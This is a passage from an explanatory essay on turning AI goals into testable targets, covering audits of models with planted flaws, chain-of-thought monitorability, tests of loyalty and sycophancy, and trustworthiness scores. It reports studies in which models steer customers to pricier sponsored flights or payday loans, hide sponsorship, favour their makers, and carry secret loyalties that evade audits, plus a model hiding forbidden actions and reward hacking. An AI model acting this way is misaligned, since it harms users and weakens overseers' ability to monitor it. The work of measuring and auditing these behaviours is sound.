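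A larger worry is that planted flaws may not resemble real ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that interpretability results on models with planted flaws depend strongly on how researchers trained the models. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases planted in medical models. The more often a model stated its bias, the more often the auditor found it without internal tools (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect). An audit of models that often state their biases may therefore mostly measure how often they do so. Karvonen and colleagues found that the kinds of tools that had helped auditors with planted flaws did not help with naturally occurring behaviour, so success rates on planted flaws probably overstate how well the tools work on real ones.

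### An audit with clean models

Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. A hypothetical audit of 40 models with a planted flaw and 40 clean ones shows why false alarms matter. Auditors with internal tools flag 30 of the flawed models and 4 of the clean ones. Auditors without the tools flag 26 of the flawed models.

The tools raise the hit rate from 65% to 75%, a gain of 10 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this gain would vary by chance between repeated audits, is

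√(0.75 × 0.25/40 + 0.65 × 0.35/40) ≈ 0.10

or about 10 points. The true gain could plausibly be anything from −10 to +30 points, so this audit can't establish that the tools help at all. (The formula assumes that the two sets of results are independent. The error can be smaller if both groups audit the same models.) The comparison also lacks the number of clean models that auditors flag without the tools. If it is zero, the tools have added four hits and four false alarms.

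Now suppose a developer uses the tools on 1,000 real models, of which 2% are flawed. The auditors flag 15 of the 20 flawed models and 98 of the 980 clean ones, so only about 13% of the 113 flagged models are flawed. One flag is therefore not enough reason to cancel a launch, but the audit still narrows the search, because a flagged model is more than six times as likely to be flawed as an average one.

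Reducing false alarms would help far more than catching the remaining flawed models. If the auditors caught all 20 flawed models, 17% of the alarms would be true. If they still caught 15 but flagged only 1% of the clean models, 60% of the alarms would be true. But by the calculation Kaur applied to harmless trials, establishing a rate that low requires testing about 300 clean models without a single alarm.

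Amodei's aim might therefore be restated as a target that Anthropic could miss: by 31 December 2027, auditors with tools for examining a model's internals would name the fault in at least 75% of 200 models with planted faults and flag none of 300 clean models. They would also beat auditors who had the same time but lacked those tools by at least 10 percentage points. An outside laboratory would choose the faults from a list graded by severity and plant them using several training methods.

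With 200 flawed models per group, the standard error of the gain falls below 5 points. Few companies could pay people to audit 500 models, so AI agents would have to do most of the auditing. The laboratory would also have to check its clean models, since Sheshadri and colleagues warn that auditors may find real faults that a model had before anyone planted one.

### Monitorability as a substitute for full understanding

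Researchers may not be able to explain a large model completely for some time. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), compares the study of AI to neuroscience and writes that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model, but that its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand".

A developer can instead measure whether an observer can tell what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an AI agent's behaviour. The monitor, usually another AI model, may read the agent's actions, activations or *chain of thought* (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer). Monitorability is easier to turn into a target than understanding is, because the monitor's predictions are right or wrong.

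OpenAI's December 2025 test suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- *Intervention* tests make a controlled change, such as adding a hint to a question, and check whether the monitor can tell that it influenced the answer.
- *Process* tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a certain theorem, and check whether the monitor can identify the steps that the model took.
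- *Outcome-property* tests check whether the monitor can predict something that testers can verify in the result, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

The score, called *g-mean²*, is the share of true cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears (*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, 2026). A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that always or never raises the alarm scores zero, because one of the two shares is zero. Deciding each case by coin toss scores 0.25.

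Most alarms can be false even when the score is good. The auditors in the invented example would score 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675, yet 87% of their alarms would be false when only 2% of models are flawed. A developer that intends to act on alarms needs a separate target for the share that are true.

Intervention tests also need to account for chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies OpenAI's published tests to another model, describes sampling 30 responses to each question with the change and 30 without it. Testers use some responses to select questions where the change has an effect, and others to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour questions where the effect looked large by chance.

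Even then, nobody can be sure which individual answers the change caused. Suppose a model picks an answer 40% of the time without a hint and 70% of the time with it. The hint could have caused as few as 30 or as many as 60 of every 100 responses, because nobody knows how many of the 70 would have been the same anyway. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) identifies this gap between what testers observe and what they want to know, and includes upper and lower bounds in its score.

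In 2025, OpenAI found most leading reasoning models fairly monitorable. Monitors did better when models reasoned at greater length, and reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and answers. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". It sees monitoring as a complement to interpretability research and suggests using the same tests to compare monitors that read activations, which would allow interpretability to be measured against a simpler method.

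### GPT-6 Astra's lower scores

The measure soon picked up a decline. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol in two of three comparisons:

| What the monitor can see | GPT-6 Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrows when the reasoning is long |
| Actions and final outputs only | Higher |
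| Everything | Lower at most lengths of output |

OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, which often leave out the evidence the monitor needs. In two evaluations, one about patients' opinions and one about destructive actions, the gap remained even when both models reasoned at length.

The improvement in the middle row is partly real. In two evaluations, Astra's final answers more often mentioned that a hint had influenced them. In another, Astra scored higher only because it was worse at hiding a forbidden action, which should not count as progress.

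At the same time, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can be both better aligned and harder to monitor, but the lower monitorability weakens some of the evidence for the better alignment. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour, that accounts for part of the drop. It could account for the whole drop only if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's behaviour on these tasks therefore probably did improve, though perhaps by less than the number of flags fell.

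Sources disagree about the cause of the decline. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* cites a report by The Information that a new technique for improving performance may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes this and says it did not intend the model to write out less of its reasoning. Pachocki points to broader trends, saying that models can do more without written reasoning, have more control over the reasoning they do write, and increasingly mix it with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. TNW (2026) notes that around forty researchers, including some from OpenAI, had already warned in July 2025 that the ability to monitor chains of thought was fragile.

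OpenAI says it will not accept further degradation "beyond a limit" without new ways of showing that its models' good behaviour carries over to new situations. It has not given a number for the limit, which would depend on how the degradation is measured. Astra's disadvantage is especially large at the medium reasoning setting, because it writes much less there than GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the gap disappears when OpenAI compares chains of thought of equal length. A limit should apply at the settings customers use, since a monitor has to work with the reasoning the model actually writes. It should also name the monitor, because a more capable one could raise the score without any change in the model.

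Outsiders would need access to the reasoning to check any of this. The team that tested Beam chose GLM-5.3-Flash for comparison partly because that model shows its full chain of thought. Apollo Research, which evaluated Astra for OpenAI, had access to Astra's reasoning for two days but not to GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it could not have verified the decline. Developers would have to solve this access problem before they could hold one another to a shared limit.

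## Loyalty: whose interests the system serves

If a bank's AI assistant correctly states the fee for a transfer at the counter but doesn't mention that transfers in the app are free, its answer is accurate and the bank earns a fee. Whether the assistant was loyal depends on whom it should be loyal to.

This makes loyalty the least defined of the open letter's eight adjectives. Unlike accuracy, loyalty depends on whom the system serves, and a deployed system has several principals. The bank's assistant acts for the company that developed the model, the bank that runs the service, and the customer who asks the question. Mentioning the app helps the customer but costs the bank a fee.

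Even loyalty to a single principal is ambiguous. *Law-Following AI*, a legal article, calls an AI agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit according to their instructions. But following instructions doesn't always benefit the principal. For example, a customer may tell the assistant to move all their savings into an account with a withdrawal penalty a month before they need the money to buy a house.

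### From professional duties to AI loyalty

Before the letter used the word, *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) treated loyalty as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a system's designers have reduced conflicts of interest, made the remaining ones visible, and put users first. Anthony Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which later published the letter.

This idea of loyalty is modeled on the fiduciary duty of doctors and lawyers. Patients tell doctors embarrassing things because they expect the doctor to use the information for their benefit. Aguirre and colleagues note that AI assistants have no such duty to their users, even though many of their makers earn money from advertising or personal data. They argue that an AI system could be even more loyal than a doctor, because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect. Since its maker still needs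 revenue, Aguirre and colleagues want that revenue to depend on whether people use the assistant, as with a subscription, rather than on what it recommends.

They also list criteria for a loyal system. The designers should remove clear conflicts of interest and tell users prominently about any that remain. Users or auditors should be able to see what the system optimises, and preferably adjust trade-offs such as that between price and privacy. These are mostly design rules, and an auditor could check them partly by reading the bank's contracts.

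Aguirre and colleagues admit that a user's "best interest" is hard to measure, since a person's interests can conflict. They separate this problem from plain disloyalty, such as a poor recommendation that earns the maker a kickback. This distinction helps anyone writing a goal, because a tester can look for specific kinds of disloyalty without first settling what is best for every customer.

The Future of Life Institute's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023), a proposal to the United Nations, cites this work and makes loyalty one of four core principles. It says AI systems should "first and foremost" consider the interests of the user or consumer. The institute sent the submission in the same month as the letter, so it had an answer to whom AI should be loyal, but it left that answer out of the letter. The submission also allows for degrees of loyalty and for loyalty to several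 parties, but it doesn't explain how to measure the degrees, so nobody could disprove a bank's claim that its assistant is "mostly loyal" to customers.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) puts the duty on companies instead. Developers and deployers of AI agents would have to act in users' best interests within the scope of the task the user delegated, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. The limit on scope helps by narrowing the duty. For example, an assistant that answers questions about fees would have to mention the free transfer, but not that the customer spends too much on taxis.

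### Servitude and harm to others

When the letter came out, the mathematician András Kornai objected on the forum LessWrong that loyalty was exactly what he and his co-authors had called the "AI-as-slave" paradigm. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) consider it unethical to subordinate intelligent beings in this way. They also argue that an agent gets better at avoiding imposed constraints as it becomes more capable, so safety should rest on something that grows with capability, such as reasoning. They draw on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who argued that any agent acting with purpose contradicts itself if it denies others' rights to freedom and well-being.

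Aguirre and colleagues had already partly answered the ethical objection. They presume that an AI assistant has no interests of its own, and suggest that if anyone could build a system that did, it probably shouldn't be used as an assistant. This doesn't answer the practical objection, but Kornai and colleagues offer no ready substitute. They describe much of their own proposal as a research plan, and although other researchers have formalised Gewirth's argument on a computer, this doesn't show that a given model will act on the conclusion. The bank still needs to know whether its assistant favours the bank over the customer.

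The other objection is that a loyal system may help its user harm somebody else. Aguirre and colleagues discuss an example from Stuart Russell in which a man has accidentally double-booked an anniversary dinner with his wife and a dinner with a visiting secretary-general, and his assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane. They reply that a truly loyal assistant would reflect its user's own manners and values, and that its designers should also set hard ethical limits and a minimum weight for other people's interests. They concede that copying the user's values would not stop a user who has bad ones.

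*Law-Following AI* proposes that agents serve their principals only within the law. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when this suits the principal, as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid the police. A tester could tell the two apart by offering an agent the same profitable crime twice, once where the authorities would probably notice and once where they wouldn't, since a henchman would be more willing the second time.

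The article prioritizes obedience to core parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, rather than to every law, and leaves open the possibility of agents taking some legal risk. Legal limits also don't prevent lawful harm, and Russell was partly worried about assistants that behave unscrupulously while obeying the law.

### Favouring an advertiser

Four kinds of disloyalty are specific enough to test: favouring the maker or an advertiser, concealing a conflict of interest, flattering the user, and serving a hidden principal. The evidence is best for advertising. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models play a travel-booking assistant. The instructions encouraged each model to favour certain airlines but did not require it. A customer then asked for a flight, and the model could recommend a sponsored one or a comparable one at roughly half the price.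 Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. On average, they did so for 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer asked to book a flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. The last two columns below cover the cases where the model brought up the sponsored alternative. Their figures are averages over the paper's results for richer and poorer customers and for different levels of reasoning.

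| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Described the sponsored flight more positively | Did not disclose the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 96% | 37% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 36% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 19% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 2% | 98% |

Newer models have since replaced these four, but their results still matter for setting goals. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the least biased recommendations of the four but was the worst at disclosing sponsorship, so a single loyalty score would hide one of these facts.

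The models can fairly be defended as loyal to the booking company, whose instructions they followed, but that doesn't excuse the deployed system, which still steered the customer to a ticket at twice the price. Better instructions don't reliably solve the problem. When Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time.

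In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the tests on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. When the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1% and 0%. Customers can protect themselves quite easily this way, but few will know to ask, so a loyalty goal should be about how models behave without that request.

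In both studies, a user in financial distress asked for help from an assistant sponsored by payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high interest. In the original tests, GPT-5.1 recommended such a loan 71% of the time. In the replication, both OpenAI models promoted one in all 100 attempts, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues counted promotions by searching for the lenders' names and similar phrases. This method can also count warnings as promotions, but a manual check found that this error rate was below 2%.

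The replication also shows how fragile such measurements are. Maier and colleagues made two errors in setting up the AI judge, and either could have led a developer to report a disloyal system as loyal. They at first allowed the judge too little text to finish its reasoning, so it returned no verdicts, and the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7%, when the original results implied about 65%. Separately, the judge had access to the tested model's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the customer. This lowered the measured rate of concealment to 3%, against about 96% in the original study.

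### Disclosing a conflict

The test for disclosure counts how often the system states the operator's interest when there is one. A notice in the terms of use shouldn't qualify, nor should one that appears after the customer has paid. Wu and colleagues note that American consumer-protection rules already treat delayed or hidden price information as potentially deceptive.

A high disclosure rate is still weak evidence of loyalty. Aguirre and colleagues expected disclosure notices to be either buried in documents nobody reads or so common that everyone dismisses them. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that disclosure helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and an alternative to switch to. With an AI agent, the customer may never see the options the agent rejected. Their example is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from competing websites but doesn't tell users how it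 weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives.

The bank could test whether disclosure works by asking 100 customers, after their conversations, whether the bank earns anything from the account the assistant recommended. If only 15 know that it does, the disclosure has failed to inform most customers of the conflict of interest.

### A paired test of 200 requests

Wu and colleagues could call a recommendation disloyal because the sponsored flight cost more and offered nothing extra. But in general, a system may recommend the worse product by mistake, and a paired test separates such mistakes from the effect of the operator's profit.

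Suppose the bank lets its assistant recommend savings accounts. A tester writes 200 requests for which one of two accounts is clearly worse for the customer, and sends each request twice, in separate conversations. The only difference is that in one conversation the assistant's instructions include a statement that the bank profits from the worse account. The assistant recommends the worse account 62 times (31%) with that statement and 18 times (9%) without it, a gap of 22 percentage points.

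The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Its standard error is between 2.9 and 4.2 points, depending on how many requests led to the worse account in both versions, so the true gap is very probably at least 14 points. Since only the stated profit differs between the versions, it must have caused the gap. It accounts for a net 44 of the 62 bad recommendations, and the other 18 match the number the assistant gets wrong anyway. Without the second version, a tester would have attributed all 62 to the bank's interest.

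The test doesn't show why the assistant responds to profit. The model may have learned in training to please whoever writes its instructions, or the wording may have sounded like an order. Every request in the test contained a conflict, so the gap isn't the share of all customers who would get bad advice. If conflicts arise in 5% of real conversations, the profit would add about 11 bad recommendations per 1,000 conversations. The test also doesn't show how much each bad recommendation costs the customer, which could be €2 a year or €500.

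A gap of zero would be even harder to interpret, because the tester changes only the information about profit in the instructions. A model trained to prefer the bank's most profitable accounts would recommend them equally often in both versions, and the gap would be zero. The tester should therefore also measure the rate of bad recommendations in each version and check whether the mistakes in the "no profit" version favour the bank.

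Measuring a small gap requires a much larger test. If the assistant recommended the worse account 9% of the time in both versions, 200 pairs would give a margin of error of nearly 6 points. A bank that wants to limit the gap to 2 points would need roughly 1,600 pairs for a margin that small.

### Favouring the maker

The same method can reveal whether a model favours the company that made it, if the tester keeps the question and swaps the company's name. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) applied this idea on a large scale, using 25 different prompts to ask 21 models from seven AI companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. Some models downplayed their own makers' controversies. The bias was too subtle to notice in normal conversation and appeared only in medium to large statistical tests, so a developer can't rule it out by having a few employees chat with the model.

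Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for various uses. On average, the models ranked their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results justified, equivalent to moving up one place in one of every five rankings. OpenAI's models did this most. The result depends on the quality of the benchmarks, which may leave out something that a product does well.

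Models don't always favor the company that developed them, though. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a test in which models estimated the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence by 2035, with different companies named in the question. Naming OpenAI made no difference to the estimates of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when the question named Google. That is still a bias, and a user who wants an honest estimate would want the goal to limit bias both for and against the developer.

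The instructions can also create a bias. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models preferred whichever company matched the identity they had been given. Models told that they were Kingo, a fictional model, strongly preferred Kingo's fictional maker. A bank that gives its assistant a name and a persona loyal to the brand may therefore unintentionally bias it towards the bank's own products. The tester should use the assistant's real instructions and then repeat the test with a neutral identity.

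### Flattery

Customer satisfaction is a poor proxy for loyalty because a system that flatters users may please them and still leave them worse off. If a customer wants to open an expensive account and the assistant praises the choice, the customer may rate the conversation highly and lose €100 a year.

When the correct answers are known, a tester can ask each question three times: neutrally, with the customer suggesting the right answer, and with the customer suggesting a wrong one. Suppose the assistant gets 97% right when asked neutrally and 85% when the customer suggests a wrong answer. The 12-point drop measures how much it gives in to the customer. The customer should state only a belief about the facts, because a preference, such as for banking in person, may make a different recommendation good advice.

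Many decisions have no correct answer to check against, so the tester has to observe what people do. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The researchers recorded which way each participant was leaning, then randomly assigned them to no chat, an ordinary AI chat, or a chat with a model instructed to be more sycophantic, before they made their final decision. The ordinary chat is an important control because any conversation might make people surer of themselves. According to the paper, concern about flattery is widespread, but there is very little evidence so far on how it affects decisions. For now, a developer can set a target for how often the assistant gives in to users, but has less basis for estimating how much harm giving in does.

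### Hidden principals

A model could also serve somebody whom neither the user nor the operator knows about. An employee or outsider who can tamper with the training data might teach it to favour a company or a politician in particular circumstances and behave normally otherwise. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted such loyalties in small open models to test whether auditors could find them. Each model favoured one politician under narrow conditions. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met the conditions and in at most 1% of conversations about a different politician.

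The auditors used five techniques, including direct questions and prompts that start the model's answer for it. They found nothing without knowing which politician the model favoured, even when they knew the conditions that activated the loyalty. When they did know the politician, they succeeded in at most 17% of attempts. An automated auditing agent that held longer conversations also couldn't reliably distinguish the trained models from untrained ones without knowing the politician.

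Testers can make up for some of this by listing plausible principals, such as the maker, the operator, large advertisers and governments, and swapping their names in otherwise identical requests. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditors full knowledge and swapped the names of five politicians, signs of loyalty appeared in 18% of attempts for the right politician and 4–8% for the others. The comparison is necessary because leading questions can produce false alarms. In one set of audits with full knowledge, the smallest untrained model gave loyal-looking answers 70% of the time.

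No behavioural test can rule out a loyalty that appears only in rare conditions. If one conversation in a million meets the conditions, and the loyalty then appears 70% of the time, a tester sampling ordinary conversations would need about 4.3 million for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and would then have to recognise it. If the condition is a secret phrase or a date after the test, it may never occur in the sample, however large, and a disloyal model would then give the same answers as a loyal one throughout the test.

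Checking how the system was made is more promising. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate samples of the training data, and it identified planted examples even when they were a small share of the data, though it became less precise as that share fell. An outside judge can do this only if the developer provides the training data, and tampering with the model after training would leave no trace in it. The bank's own instructions to the assistant are much easier to check because they are short enough for a person to read.

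## Trustworthiness: combining several properties into one judgement

The open letter calls for systems that are "trustworthy" as well as accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent and robust. This counts some things twice, because trustworthiness usually includes those five properties. A bank that has already set goals for its assistant's accuracy, robustness and loyalty has to decide whether "trustworthy" is another goal or only a summary of the ones it has.

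### Deserving trust and being trusted

A system deserves trust if it does what people rely on it to do, but people trust it if they believe it will. A fluent assistant that quotes last year's fees may get more trust than it deserves, and a clumsy one that is always right may get less.

*Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls these actual and perceived trustworthiness. It reviews 43 papers from AIES and FAccT, two major conferences on AI ethics, and finds that researchers often confuse the two kinds of trustworthiness. Some researchers measured perception, using rating scales or counting how often participants went along with an AI system's answer. Others used technical scores such as precision, which describe the system, but little theory connected the two kinds of measure. In 34 of the 43 papers, the researchers gave no explicit method for checking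 their claims about trustworthiness. Five of the other nine used surveys.

User surveys can't establish whether a system deserves trust, because users often don't know when it has failed them. A customer who is told that a transfer costs €5 when it costs €8 may give the assistant a high rating because they won't discover the error until their bank statement arrives.

To find out whether trust is deserved, a tester has to check customers' actions against an answer key. Suppose the assistant gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and customers act on 88 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones. They follow 98% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, so their trust barely depends on whether the assistant is correct, though a survey would probably find them very satisfied. The bank could try to get customers to follow fewer wrong answers without following fewer right ones, for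 instance by having the assistant say when it is unsure.

Perceived trust is still worth tracking, since a correct answer that nobody believes helps nobody. It just shouldn't count as evidence about the system.

### Three lists of ingredients

NIST, the American standards institute, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework*: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. A 2022 vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way, then gives a longer list of examples. TrustLLM, a 2024 benchmark for language models, has eight dimensions: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics, transparency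 and accountability.

The lists overlap a good deal, but they disagree in places that matter to an auditor:

| Property | NIST | ISO | TrustLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Part of "valid and reliable" | Separate item | Roughly "truthfulness" |
| Robustness | Part of "valid and reliable" | Separate item | Separate dimension |
| Fairness | Separate item | Not listed | Separate dimension |
| Usability | Not listed | Separate item | Not listed |
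| Machine ethics | Not listed | Not listed | Separate dimension |
| Accountability | Joined with transparency | Separate item | Named, but without a test |

An auditor who checked a recruitment tool against ISO's list alone could pass it without asking whether it favours men. None of the three lists includes loyalty.

TrustLLM lists eight dimensions of trustworthiness but tests only six, leaving out transparency and accountability. Researchers are more interested in transparency than in any other item on ISO's list. Mehrotra and colleagues found it in 21 of the 43 papers they examined, and safety in three.

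People also change the lists to suit their subject. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from NIST's framework and arrives at four themes of its own. One theme is whether a system that modifies itself really improves, a question that hardly arises for a system that doesn't change after development.

The choice of list affects how much each property counts, even if a tester weights every item on the list equally. Robustness makes up a sixth of a total based on TrustLLM's six tested dimensions, but it shares a seventh with accuracy and reliability in a total based on NIST's seven characteristics.

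### What happens when the dimensions are added up

Suppose a tester scores two systems out of 100:

| | Accuracy | Robustness | Privacy | Equal weights | Half the weight on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 70 | 73.3 | 77.5 |
| System B | 75 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 75 |

B leads with equal weights, but A leads if accuracy gets half the weight and the other two properties get a quarter each. If *w* is the weight on accuracy and the other two share the rest equally, A scores 65 + 25*w* and B always scores 75, so A leads whenever *w* is above 0.4. The ranking therefore depends on whether accuracy deserves 35% or 45% of the weight, which nobody can measure.

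The difficulty of each test can also change which system ranks higher. If the tester switches to an easier robustness test on which both systems fail half as often, A's robustness score rises to 80 and B's to 90. With equal weights, A now leads 80 to 78.3, although neither system has changed.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a real composite score with this problem. The score combines public evidence on ten models, including their sycophancy, privacy, transparency and resistance to attack. The paper warns that putting all the results on one scale does not make the underlying tests equivalent, and 13 of the 70 basic entries are estimates. It therefore plays down the ranking of models, but most readers of a league table won't be as careful.

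Real systems have uneven profiles like A's and B's. iAfrica reports that in Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon best resisted prompt injection. A buyer whose agent reads strangers' emails could reasonably choose a different model from a buyer whose agent writes code unsupervised.

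The alternative is to set a minimum score for every dimension. With a minimum of 65, B passes and A fails because it scores 60 on robustness, however accurate it is. NIST's framework supports this approach, since it describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristic.

Setting minimums still involves value judgements. If the tester required 80 for accuracy and 55 for robustness, A would pass and B would fail. But a buyer can argue about each minimum separately by asking what happens to customers when a system scores below it, whereas it is hard to say what a weight of 0.4 means for anyone.

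Each added minimum also raises the chance that a good system fails because of test error. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good system and the errors are independent, a good system fails at least one of three tests 14% of the time, and at least one of eight tests 34% of the time. A long list of minimums therefore needs larger tests or a right to retest with new questions.

### A score for the reliability of agents

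Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, built a composite for just one ingredient on these lists. They borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to split reliability into four dimensions with 12 metrics:

- *Consistency*: whether an agent gets the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost, when it repeats a task.
- *Robustness*: how much of its success rate survives tool failures, changed data formats and reworded instructions. They did not test deliberate attacks.
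- *Predictability*: whether its stated confidence matches its results and separates successes from failures.
- *Safety*: how often it breaks a rule, such as the ban on unauthorised changes, and how serious the violations are.

The consistency metric shows how much reliability differs from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its outcome consistency is (2*p* − 1)². Five successes in five attempts score 1, as do five failures, while four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. An agent that failed every task in the same way and predicted its failures would get full marks for both consistency and predictability, so these scores can only supplement an accuracy score.

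The overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is an average of three parts, so whether an agent gets the same result each time counts for a ninth of the total, as does whether it costs the same each time. Few customers would agree with that weighting. Rabanser and colleagues call their weights a default and advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their purpose.

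They treat safety as a hard constraint instead of including it in the average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average. That is the right decision, but their safety score has some of the same problem. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a severe one as 1. An agent with one severe violation per 100 tasks scores 0.99, as does an agent with four minor ones, so a buyer needs to see the number of severe violations separately.

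The evaluation covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 165 tasks for a general assistant and 26 customer-service tasks for an airline, with five runs per task. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. Scores for the separate dimensions are more informative than the overall score. Newer models were better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but they were still inconsistent, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well with broken tools, but many did worse when the request was reworded.

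The customer-service test originally had 50 tasks, but earlier researchers had found errors in 24. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' calibration also improved, because a wrong answer key makes a rightly confident agent look overconfident. One faulty test can therefore lower scores on several dimensions, and an average of those scores would count the same fault more than once.

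Two benchmarks are a narrow basis for conclusions about agents in general. Each agent also ran in only one software setup, and an AI model judged the rule violations. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and warn that developers could game the metrics. They suggest that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into full use, with stricter requirements for agents that act without human review.

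### The AI Safety Index

Three years after its letter asking for trustworthy AI, the Future of Life Institute was grading AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The indicators range from benchmark results to protection for whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent the companies a survey, which five of them answered.

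Seven outside experts, including Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade per domain, although not every expert graded every domain. They could choose how to weigh the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the experts' grades to get a score for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score, using the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0.

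| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
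| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

(The institute's text gives OpenAI a C+, but a C+ starts at 2.3, so the C in its table is right.)

Small differences in the total mean little. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud by a hundredth of a point, although Alibaba Cloud has the same letter or a better one in every domain. The order depends on decimals that the letter grades don't show. The institute also keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means everyone chose C or half chose A and half chose F.

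The index mostly measures how companies behave. Only four of its 37 indicators are benchmark results for models, and they would make up about 7% of the total score if every indicator in their domain had equal weight. One of the four, TrustLLM, is itself a composite. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) rightly warns buyers that the scores do not certify how safely a model performs in production.

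The institute concedes that it can't verify companies' claims and can hardly tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Some indicators also reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with critics of the industry, for example by answering the institute's own survey or endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

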